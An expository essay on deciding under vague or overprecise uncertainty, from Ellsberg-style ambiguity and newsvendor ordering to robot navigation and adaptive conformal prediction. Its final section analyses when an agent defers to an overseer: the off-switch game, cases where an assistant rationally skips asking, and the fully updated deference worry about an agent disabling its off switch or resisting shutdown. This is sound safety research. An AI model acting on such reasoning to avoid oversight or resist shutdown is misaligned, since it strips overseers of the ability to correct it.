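In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, Hill (2013) defends the restriction by looking at what the agent itself expects to learn. If it expects to hear whether the ball is yellow and nothing else, carrying out its plans requires a set that meets the condition. If it thinks it might also learn nothing, it has more freedom. Its preference for black or yellow today is then not a plan for one particular piece of news, so changing that preference after the news doesn't necessarily break a plan. Hill also argues that such an agent accepts free information whenever it wouldn't lose other information it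 was expecting by doing so.

However, accepting the offer can change the agent's present beliefs before any news arrives. In Ellsberg's urn, it seems the agent would have to doubt that there are 30 red balls as soon as someone promises to say whether the drawn ball is yellow. This is a serious drawback, because the agent was meant to be cautious only about things it didn't know.

### Elga's two bets

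Caution can also make an agent turn down a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, so they put the chance of rain anywhere between 10% and 80%. They know in advance that they will get two offers, one right after the other, and they will learn nothing about the weather in between.

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry |
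|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | +$15 |
| B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

If the person scores each bet separately by its lowest expected value, A gets −$5 (when the chance of rain is 80%) and B gets −$7.50 (when it is 10%). They therefore refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5. Nobody with a single credence would refuse both, because refusing A requires a credence in rain of at least 60%, and refusing B requires one of at most 40%.

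Elga looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but doesn't require an exact credence when the evidence is vague. One rule would use the midpoint of the range, 45%, making a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague for an exact credence, it seems too vague for an exact price as well. Another rule would narrow the range after each choice, so that someone who refuses A must then put the chance of rain at 60% or more. But then putting on a raincoat could make someone more confident of rain without any new evidence.

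The person could also plan to accept B if they refuse A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused A or has never heard of it. A rule that requires her to accept B only if she has refused A therefore depends on a difference she doesn't care about. The same objection applies to judging the two refusals together as an irrational sequence. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have exact credences.

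Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* gives the best reply on behalf of maxmin. The agent misses out on the $5 only because it scored A without considering what it would do next. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because adding B guarantees $5 while refusing B leaves a lowest expected value of −$5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B and get nothing. An agent that foresees this accepts A.

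Chandler proves the result for any range. Let a be the lowest chance of rain. B alone has a lowest expected value of

15a − 10(1 − a) = 25a − 10.

If a is above 40%, this is positive, so an agent that refused A would accept B. If a is 40% or less, refusing A guarantees no more than $0, while accepting it guarantees at least $5, because the agent can then accept B too. Either way, a maxmin agent takes at least one bet. The proof assumes that the agent expects to choose rationally, remember its first choice and keep the same opinion about rain.

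This also answers the objection about Sally. A maxmin Sally wouldn't refuse A in the first place, but if she had, she would treat B just as if she had never heard of A. She values B more when she already has A because B protects her against losing A, just as insurance is worth more to someone who owns a house. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue against Elga that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

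More permissive rules have the same problem. One allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, and Chandler shows that an agent following it may still refuse both bets. Even the maxmin agent misses the $5 if it learns about B only after refusing A. The shop avoids this problem when it averages over its possible widening factors, because the average is a single distribution, however wide.

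### When the other side knows more

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's subjects are misapplying a sensible habit. People who buy a used car or bet on a horse often deal with someone who knows more or can influence the odds, so they learn to avoid bets with unknown chances. They keep the habit in the experiment, where nobody is working against them. Siniscalchi doubts that this explains a pattern found in so many countries and age groups, and notes that some experimenters have tried to control for it. Whatever its cause, avoiding unknown odds can protect an agent from a better-informed trader.

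Suppose a trader has seen thousands of the shop's forecasts and knows that the true widening factor is 2.5, while the shop still has only its ten past errors. Consider the ticket that pays a dollar if demand is above 120. A shop that averages over the possible factors values it at about 16 cents and will trade at that price. The trader knows it is worth 21 cents, buys it, and gains 5 cents on average. A maxmin shop that considers every factor from 1.4 to 3.4 would pay at most 8 cents for the ticket and wouldn't sell it for less than 28, so this trader can't expect to profit.

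The wide gap between the two prices also turns away customers who have no special knowledge, such as a supplier who would pay 20 cents to insure against a rush of orders. The averaging shop can do better by considering who is asking. It can sell to the supplier at 20 cents and treat the trader's eagerness to buy at 16 as evidence that the ticket is worth more.

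## When does caution stop the agent from acting, and can its record prevent that?

The maxmin shop is so cautious about ticket prices that it turns away some ordinary customers. With wider estimates, the same caution can make an agent stop doing business altogether.

### When the order drops to zero

Under Scarf's rule, which plans for the worst demand distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, this happens suddenly. Suppose again that each unit costs 9 and sells for 10, so the critical fraction is 0.1, and that mean demand is 100. If the shop orders anything under the rule, it orders 100 minus 4/3 of the standard deviation.

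| Widening factor | Standard deviation | Order | Lowest expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 87 | 70 |
| 1.95 | 19.5 | 74 | 42 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 3.3 | 33 | 56 | 1 |
| 3.4 | 34 | 0 | 0 |

To find the threshold, consider how likely it could be that no customers come at all. Let x be the probability of no customers, and suppose that demand otherwise equals a single number m. To have mean μ and standard deviation σ, this distribution must satisfy

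(1 − x) × m = μ and (1 − x) × m² = μ² + σ².

Squaring the first equation and dividing by the second gives 1 − x = μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²). No other distribution with the same mean and standard deviation makes an empty shop more likely. In this worst case, even the first unit sells only with probability 1 − x, so ordering is worthwhile only if

price × μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²) > cost.

If η is the critical fraction, this simplifies to

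σ ÷ μ < √(η ÷ (1 − η)).

At a critical fraction of 0.1, the right-hand side is 1/3, so the shop stops ordering when the standard deviation passes 33.3, or 3.33 times the stated figure. At that point, the worst case is a 10% chance of no customers and a 90% chance of 111. Each unit costs 9 and brings in 9 on average, so every order from zero to 56 breaks even. With any wider spread, each unit loses money and the best order is zero.

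The shop's ten past errors put the factor between 1.4 and 3.4. If the shop applied Scarf's rule with a factor of 3.4, it would close, even though ordering 56 units would still earn it about 40 if demand were normal. If it instead maximised expected profit under a normal forecast, it would stop only when the factor reached 7.8, where the forecast would give a 10% chance of no customers.

Thin profit margins make the problem worse. The threshold factor is 30 at a unit cost of 1 and 10 at a unit cost of 5, but only 1.8 at a critical fraction of 0.03. Closing may also be permanent, because if the shop learns about demand only from its sales, it gets no more data once it stops ordering and can't find out that its estimate of the spread was too high.

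### Neither buying nor selling

An investor can decline to trade without expecting a disaster. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) studied how an investor who dislikes unknown probabilities divides wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. They used non-additive probabilities, which allow the credences in an event and its opposite to add up to less than 1. They showed that this investor neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short at any price within a certain range. Under ordinary expected utility, the investor would stay out at only one price.

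The maxmin shop's ticket, which pays a dollar if demand is above 120, works the same way. Across the range of widening factors, the chance of winning is at least 8% and the chance of losing is at least 72%. The two minimums add to 80%, and the missing 20% corresponds to the 20-cent gap between the shop's buying price of 8 cents and its selling price of 28 cents.

Uncertainty about the widening factor doesn't create such a gap for every asset. If a share were worth exactly one dollar per customer, its expected value would be $100 whatever the factor, so the shop would buy it below $100 and sell it above $100. An overprecise agent with no doubt about its mean therefore stops trading an asset only if the asset's expected value depends on the spread.

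The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different kind of inertia in 1986. Under his rule, an agent with a set of probabilities leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability in the set. For normal demand and factors between 1.4 and 3.4, each order between 56 and 82 units is best for some factor. A shop that already orders an amount in that range, such as 60 or 80, will therefore keep ordering it. A shop that still orders 87, the amount based on its uncorrected forecast, will accept a cut to 82 but not a direct cut to 75, because 87 earns slightly more than 75 if the factor is only 1.4.

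Bewley's rule can keep an overconfident habit going, but it also prevents the sudden closure. Suppose the shop considers every distribution with a standard deviation of 34. Ordering nothing is better than ordering 74 under some of these distributions but not all of them, so under the rule the shop stays open if it is already open and stays closed if it has never opened.

### The robot that froze in a crowd

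Robots that move among people have a similar problem. A robot predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, when the environment is complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists.

The robot may stop because its uncertainty grows as it predicts further ahead. Each further second adds some error, with no new observation to reduce it. If each second adds an independent error with a standard deviation of half a metre, the standard deviation of the total error reaches two metres after 16 seconds. In a crowd, people's possible positions soon cover the whole floor. Some engineers therefore tried to build more precise models of individual walkers, and others simply kept the predicted spread small.

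Trautman and Krause found that the spread of a robot's predictions had little to do with whether it froze. Trautman explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person intends to go. If several people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, and the robot has to go around them even when they would let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that tried to make way for people hit the wall.

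The robot wrongly predicted that people would ignore it. People in crowds adjust their paths to one another and make room. Trautman and Krause built a model that predicts all the paths jointly, including the robot's own, and gives a low probability to any combination in which two paths come too close. The model therefore predicts that people will steer around the robot's path, which leaves the robot routes that separate predictions would rule out.

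Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version of the joint model did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. An agent's failure to act is not always caused by predictions that are too wide. Narrower predictions would have made this robot overprecise and still left it stuck in a dense crowd.

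### Letting caution depend on the record

When the model's quality does vary, a robot can adjust its caution as it goes. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying near a walking person. The drone assumes that the person prefers the direct route to a known goal, and gives each possible step a probability proportional to

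exp(β × value of the step).

The prediction treats all steps as equally likely when β is zero and concentrates on the best steps as β rises. The drone assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them after each step, giving older steps less weight. If the person swerves around spilt coffee that is missing from the drone's model, low values of β become more likely and the prediction spreads out. It narrows again when the person returns to the expected route.

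Fisac and colleagues point out a trade-off between safety and "liveness", the ability to keep operating. If a prediction gives every position some probability, no path is absolutely safe, so someone has to choose an acceptable risk, which Fisac and colleagues set at a 1% chance of collision. They also assumed that the person doesn't react to the drone, so a dense crowd could still stop it for the reason Trautman gives.

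Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, develops a general theory of caution that depends on past fit. The agent has a set Q of models, gives each a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It also fears that none of them is right. It scores an action a by the average robust control criterion:

V(a) = sum over q in Q of weight(q) × minimum over p of [E_p(u) + R(p‖q) ÷ κ].

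This applies the multiplier criterion to each model separately and then averages the results. R is the relative entropy, as before, and κ measures how concerned the agent is that its models are wrong. The agent maximises expected utility when κ is close to zero, and scores each action by the worst outcome its models allow when κ is very large.

What is new is that κ depends on the record. After t observations,

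κ = (1 ÷ ct) × ln(best likelihood among all alternatives ÷ best likelihood among the models in Q),

where c is a positive constant. The alternatives are a much broader set of distributions that includes the true one. If they explain the record far better than the agent's own models do, κ is high.

### A coin that neither model fits

In Lanzani's simplest example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out yields 0. The agent considers two models, one in which the coin lands heads 90% of the time and one in which it lands heads 40% of the time. The true figure is 60%.

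An ordinary Bayesian becomes almost certain of the 40% model, because that model is closer than the other to the true distribution in relative entropy. It therefore keeps betting on tails forever and loses 0.2 per toss on average, when it could decline to bet and lose nothing.

Now add the concern. In the long run, the average misfit per toss is the relative entropy of the truth from the 40% model:

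0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 0.081.

So κ settles at 0.081 ÷ c. Under the 40% model, the score for betting on tails is

−(1/κ) × ln(0.6 × exp(−κ) + 0.4 × exp(κ)),

which is positive only if κ is below ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If c is less than 0.2, κ ends up above this level and the agent stays out. It still doesn't know that heads is the better bet, but it has stopped losing money.

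### Lenient, demanding and sophisticated agents

Lanzani calls an agent that uses this formula statistically sophisticated. A lenient agent attributes too much of the misfit to chance, for example by dividing by t² instead of t, so its concern fades even though its models keep failing. A demanding agent, which might divide by the square root of t, expects short records to match the true frequencies closely, a mistake psychologists call belief in the law of small numbers.

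Lanzani proves what each agent does if none of its models is right and its behaviour settles on one action.

| Agent | Concern in the long run | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Falls to zero | Best expected utility under the closest models |
| Sophisticated | Settles at the average misfit divided by c | Best score under the average robust control criterion, using the closest models |
| Demanding | Grows without limit | Best worst-case result among everything the models allow |

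The demanding agent is most at risk of paralysis. The shop's normal forecast includes some probability that almost no customers will come, so a demanding shop will eventually order almost nothing, however small the error in its model.

Lanzani then asks which agents meet two standards. An agent is safe if its long-run average payoff is at least about what it could have guaranteed whatever the outcome. It is consistent if, whenever one of its models is close enough to the truth, its average payoff is about as high as the best action's. For any margin of error, some value of c lets the sophisticated rule meet both standards. In some decision problems, no rule that is always more lenient or always more demanding can meet both.

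The coin example shows why each alternative fails. The lenient agent isn't safe because it keeps betting on tails. For the demanding agent, suppose instead that the closest model gives heads a 59% probability, which is almost exactly right. The misfit is only 0.0002 per toss, but if the agent divides the total misfit by the square root of t, its concern keeps growing. After about three million tosses it stops betting on heads and gives up an average gain of 0.2 per toss. With c at 0.1, the sophisticated agent's concern is 0.002, so it keeps betting on heads.

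The proof that the sophisticated rule succeeds assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. This excludes problems like choosing among slot machines, where playing one machine reveals nothing about the others. Lanzani's agents also care only about the present payoff, so they never try an action just to learn from it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The right c depends on the problem, and Lanzani doesn't offer one that works for every problem. Any value below 0.2 is enough if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent with the same two models needs a c of about 0.05 to be safe whatever the coin's true chance is. A c that low can make an agent refuse good bets. Suppose the agent's only model puts heads at 55% and the true figure is 70%. Betting on heads would gain 0.4 per toss on average, more than the agent expects, but the model's poor fit would raise κ to 0.94,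 far above the 0.2 at which this agent stops betting.

The concern measures how badly the models fit but ignores the direction of the error, which matters for an overprecise agent. If the shop's stated standard deviation is 10, the misfit per forecast is 0.73 when the true one is 19.5 and 0.32 when it is 5. A shop whose ranges are twice as wide as they should be would therefore become more cautious, when it should become bolder. The shop should correct the width of its ranges first. The corrected forecast would fit the record better, and the remaining concern would reflect only the errors that widening can't fix.

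More concern can also make an existing mistake worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices, and who already bids too low. Because the buyer's beliefs fit the results poorly, the buyer becomes warier of trading, and a bid of zero is attractive because its result is certain. By contrast, people who work too much because they misunderstand a complicated tax system would respond to more concern by working less, which brings them closer to their best choice.

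### Why behaviour can cycle

The sophisticated agent may never settle on one action. Suppose it sees the coin only when it bets. While it stays out, the total misfit stays the same but t keeps growing, so κ falls. Once κ drops below 0.405, the agent bets on tails again, and the misfit builds up until it stays out again. In the long run, it bets in a fraction 5c of rounds and loses an average of c per round. It therefore bets in half of all rounds if c is 0.1, and in 5% of them if c is 0.01.

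Lanzani applies the same mechanism to a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy. The bank's model doesn't account for the extra variability in inflation that aggressive policy causes. Under the conservative policy, the model predicts well and the bank regains confidence in it. The bank then tries the aggressive policy, the forecasts fail, and it returns to the conservative one. If c is small enough, neither policy can be permanent. Lanzani proves that if the shares of time spent on each policy converge, they converge to values at which the average misfit leaves the bank indifferent between the two, so it has little reason to break the cycle.

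Fudenberg and Mudekereza worry more about such cycles, because frequent policy changes can damage a central bank's credibility. They add a preference for simple worst cases, which concentrate probability on few outcomes. The agent can easily imagine a simple worst case for a risky action by putting most of the probability on the bad outcome. A safe action has the same payoff whatever happens, so imagining a worst case doesn't make it less attractive. Under their assumptions, a strong enough preference for simplicity ends the cycle, and the agent always chooses the safe action.

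This improves long-run results if the safe action is the best one. If it isn't, the agent has replaced a harmful cycle with permanent inaction. Occasional risky choices would give it a chance to discover that its models work better than it expected.

### Widening after every miss

An agent can also adjust its caution after each error without any model of the errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply this idea to split conformal prediction by changing the miss rate that sets the width of the next range:

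next rate = current rate + step × (target rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the last range and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, each miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range. Each hit raises it by 0.05 points.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. If the rate falls below zero, the method reports an unlimited range, which can't miss, so the rate must rise again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The rate therefore can't drift far, and this limits how far the total number of misses can stray from the target. After T forecasts, starting from a rate of 10%, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most

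(0.9 + step) ÷ (step × T).

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of stock prices. For some stocks, ranges with a fixed miss rate failed for long periods, as with the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage throughout.

The guarantee is weak for an agent with a short record. With a step of 0.005, the limit after T forecasts is 181 ÷ T, so a shop would need 18,100 forecasts, or almost 350 years of weekly forecasts, to be sure of coming within one percentage point of the target. A step of 0.1 cuts this to 1,000 forecasts but makes the ranges unstable. Two misses in a row would take the rate from 10% to −8%, and the shop would then report an unlimited range for the next eight forecasts.

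The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole sequence, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than the usual guarantee. A method can hit the target exactly by mixing unlimited and empty ranges, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a mixture as a deliberately useless baseline. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) therefore also tries to keep the average width small.

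An unlimited range can stop an agent from acting if the agent plans for the worst outcome in that range. The shop would have to plan for having no customers, so it would order nothing.

### Adjusting the decision directly

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the ranges and adjust how boldly the agent acts:

next boldness = current boldness + step × (target loss − actual loss).

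Losses lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the shop's boldness is the size of its order, and its loss is the share of the order left unsold. The target loss is 10% and the step is 50. If the shop orders 87 units and sells 60, its loss is 31%, so it orders about 76 next time. After a week when it sells everything, it orders 5 more.

The guarantee depends on the agent having a safe level of boldness. If the agent stays at or below that level for K rounds, its average loss must be no higher than the target. Then after t rounds,

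average loss ≤ target + ((starting boldness − safe boldness) ÷ step + K) ÷ t.

An order of zero wastes nothing, so the shop's safe level is zero and K is 1. After 100 weeks, its average waste can't exceed 12.7%, however demand behaves. The rule also can't leave the shop without stock forever, because a week with no stock has no waste and the next order therefore rises by 5.

But Lekeufack and colleagues give no guarantee about utility. Because the shop orders more whenever its waste is below the target, its average waste tends towards 10%. At a unit cost of 9 and a price of 10, wasting a tenth of the stock leaves almost no profit. The best order, 75 units, wastes only about 1.2%, but the shop would need a reliable demand forecast to know that it should set its target there. Where no safe action exists, as with a vehicle that can't stop in time, the guarantee they do give doesn't apply.

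Lekeufack and colleagues compared both methods on a simulated robot that had to cross a busy area, using recorded paths of real pedestrians.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 seconds | Yes |
| Avoids adaptive conformal ranges | 24.7 to 27.2 seconds | Yes |
| Adjusts boldness, small step | 20.0 seconds | Yes |
| Adjusts boldness, larger steps | 16.2 to 17.4 seconds | No |
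| Always cautious | Never | No |

The robot that used adaptive ranges could freeze after mispredicting someone far away, because the error widened its ranges for everyone until no path was left. Standing still wasn't always safe, since pedestrians sometimes walked into it. The robot that adjusted its boldness reacted only to how close people actually came, so it could ignore errors that didn't affect its route. The test used a single scene with one starting point and one goal, and the pedestrians were recorded, so they couldn't make room for the robot as live ones might.

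In a simulation of stock trading, the same rule had to limit yearly losses to 25%, not counting gains. When the agent's predictions were slightly worse than useless, the rule kept losses at that limit, but other strategies earned more. A rule that allows more risk whenever losses are below the target will keep an agent trading even when its record is a good reason to stop.

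## When should the agent hand the decision to an overseer?

An agent with a poor record can also propose an action to an overseer, such as a manager or a customer, and wait for approval. This seems to suit an agent that distrusts its own uncertainty estimates. But asking takes up the overseer's time, so the agent has to judge when it is worthwhile, and it makes that judgement with the same estimates that have been too narrow.

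### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice with a robot that works for a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly how much a certain action is worth to them. Call this worth U. The robot can

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

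A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. Proposing is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, and

gain from asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, because the human will stop it only in the bad cases. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would gain nothing by allowing it, since whether lightning struck wouldn't depend on U.

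*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, a gain of 0.5.

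### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by conditionalising. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of several facts E. If it chooses an option f before learning, it can expect

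maximum over f of E[u(f)].

If it learns first, it can expect

sum over E of P(E) × maximum over f of E[u(f) | E].

The second figure can't be lower than the first. If the agent ignored what it learned and took the option that looked best beforehand, it would get the first figure on average. Choosing the best option for each fact it might learn does at least as well.

All these averages use the agent's own probabilities. The theorem guarantees that the agent won't expect to lose by learning, but an overprecise agent can still greatly underestimate how much it would gain.

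### How narrow estimates hide the value of asking

Suppose the action's worth is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance h of its mean m, and m is positive. Asking helps only if the range extends below zero, which requires h to be greater than m. The worth is then negative with probability (h − m) ÷ 2h, and the average loss in those cases is (h − m) ÷ 2. The overseer prevents this loss, so

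gain from asking = (h − m)² ÷ 4h.

Now suppose that the agent's record implies a widening factor of 2. The mean stays at 40.

| Stated range | Gain from asking | Corrected range | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | −60 to 140 | 9 |
| 5 to 75 | 0 | −30 to 110 | 3.2 |

The first agent underestimates the gain by a factor of 18. The second sees no reason to ask, because its range contains no bad outcomes.

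If asking costs c, the agent should ask once h reaches

m + 2c + 2√(c(m + c)).

If asking costs 5, an agent should ask when its range is at least as wide as −40 to 120. The first agent's stated range must be widened by a factor of 1.6 to reach that width, and the second's by a factor of 2.3. If asking costs 2, factors of 1.25 and 1.8 are enough. If the correct factor is 2 for both agents, the first should ask at either cost and the second only at the lower one. If they trust their stated ranges, neither will ask at either cost.

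The effect also occurs when the range has no sharp ends. If the worth follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40, raising the standard deviation from 20 to 40 increases the gain about twentyfold, from 0.17 to 3.3.

Widening an agent's uncertainty estimates beyond what its record supports could make it more willing to ask, but less effective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot with noisy information about a customer's preferences. The robot did best when its stated uncertainty was correct. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait for approval, but it got less value for the customer, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

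### When the overseer makes mistakes

So far the overseer has always been right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also work out the robot's choice when the human sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it should ask when

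σ² × (how strongly approval depends on U) > |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot).

The first bracket is the average increase in the probability of approval per unit of U. The formula multiplies it by the robot's own variance, so a robot that understates its variance also underestimates the benefit of asking.

Neth adds errors to the hotel example. Alice might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. Let ε be the chance that her answer is the wrong way round. If Rob follows her answer, asking is worth

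40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

On Rob's original, too-narrow range, asking is worth less than the 40 he gets from booking without asking once ε, the chance that Alice is wrong, exceeds about 1.2%. On the corrected range of −60 to 140, asking is worth 49 − 58ε, so Rob should ask unless Alice is wrong more than 15.5% of the time. If she is wrong 10% of the time, Rob should ask, but his original range would lead him to book without asking.

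*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a related result for a robot that learns what a person wants from their past choices. If the person's judgement is limited, the robot will stay under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about their preferences. A robot that predicts only a single value for each option doesn't meet this condition. The paper also shows that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look error-prone to the robot, because they may choose differently next time.

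Good's theorem still holds when Alice makes mistakes, but it covers learning her answer, not obeying it. Suppose she is wrong 2% of the time. On the stated range, a refusal is so surprising that Rob puts a lot of weight on her being wrong, and a booking she has refused still seems worth 2.8 on average. He would therefore book whatever she said, so hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once. Obeying her is worth slightly less, 39.7. On the corrected range, the same refusal means that the booking is worth about −25, so Rob should obey it.

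Neth accepts that nobody should want a robot to obey mistaken orders, provided the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly, and this condition requires someone to specify the robot's starting beliefs correctly instead. Overprecision is one way for those beliefs to be wrong. A designer who can't remove it can at least use the robot's track record to correct for it.

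### Caution and self-doubt can weaken deference

Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise. Neth doubts that any real agent should be certain of this. Exact conditionalising is computationally intractable in large problems, and a physical machine can always malfunction. If an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some decision in which it does better to refuse free information.

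An overprecise agent has good reason to doubt that it will act correctly on an overseer's answer, since it already knows that it misjudges evidence. Suppose Alice never makes a mistake, but Rob has a 2% chance of doing the opposite of what she wants after hearing her answer. The arithmetic is the same as when her answers were wrong, so on the stated range Rob should book without asking, and self-doubt has made Rob less willing to consult someone who is always right. The problem goes away if Alice's decision takes effect directly, for example through a switch that cuts Rob's power, because Rob then cannot misuse her decision.

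Neth's other worry is ambiguity aversion, which can lead an agent to avoid information, as it did when the trader offered to report on Ellsberg's urn. This can't happen in the basic off-switch game, because asking a perfect overseer is at least as good as acting whatever the action is worth, so even the most cautious agent can ask. But it can happen when asking reduces the payoff. Suppose Rob's stated range is −10 to 90, asking reduces the payoff by 5, and, judging by Rob's record, the widening factor could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4. Booking at once is worth 40 whatever the factor is. Asking is worth least at a factor of 1.4, where it yields 43.2 − 5 = 38.2, so a maxmin Rob books without asking. At the best estimate of 1.95, asking would have been worth 3.5 more than booking at once, even after subtracting the 5.

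Doubt about the overseer works the same way. If Rob thinks that Alice is wrong between 0% and 20% of the time, a maxmin Rob plans for 20%. Asking is then worth only 37.4, even with the corrected range of −60 to 140 and nothing deducted for asking. If Rob instead averaged over the possible error rates and used 10%, asking would be worth 43.2.

Whether a cautious agent defers depends on what it is cautious about, so a designer who wants it to defer has to check this. An agent that looked at the worst single outcome would ask a perfect overseer, because a booking could turn out very badly and asking can lose no more than its cost. An agent that was unsure of the mean might also ask, since that uncertainty would lower the worst case for booking.

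### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job was written for version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

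| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person, answering as before, blocks only the disastrous combination of modern code and version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. A perfectly rational assistant therefore avoids oversight half the time, even though it wants exactly what a perfectly rational person wants.

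Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can, counterintuitively, make the assistant defer less. In a second variant of the game, the person at first knows only that the computer runs either some version of 1 or version 2.0, and the assistant does best by always asking. Once the person knows the exact version, the assistant should run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send short messages can also make it ask less often. But if it can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies.

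These results assume that both sides know how reliable their observations are, which an overprecise assistant doesn't. Suppose the assistant identifies the code correctly with probability q. The policy of running apparent legacy code without asking is worth (8q − 1) ÷ 4, which is better than always asking only if q is above 62.5%. An assistant that is 95% sure of its identifications expects 1.65 from this policy. If its record shows that it is right only 60% of the time, the policy is really worth 0.95, and it should always ask.

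### When the agent has nothing more to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that their model is limited because the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this possibility, along with overconfident agents and irrational humans, among the conditions under which the deference result no longer holds.

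Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure what people want can keep studying them until it expects to learn nothing more of value. From then on, it has no reason to let anyone stop it. If its method for learning what people want was faulty, it may then pursue the wrong goal without anyone being able to correct it. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off from the start, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

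Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who helped to write the off-switch paper. Russell replies that the agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if it had started by giving the right one zero probability, so an agent with broad enough starting beliefs will remain uncertain and keep asking before it does anything that might be harmful. Yudkowsky answers that the agent will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, when it expects further information to be worth less than what it takes to get it.

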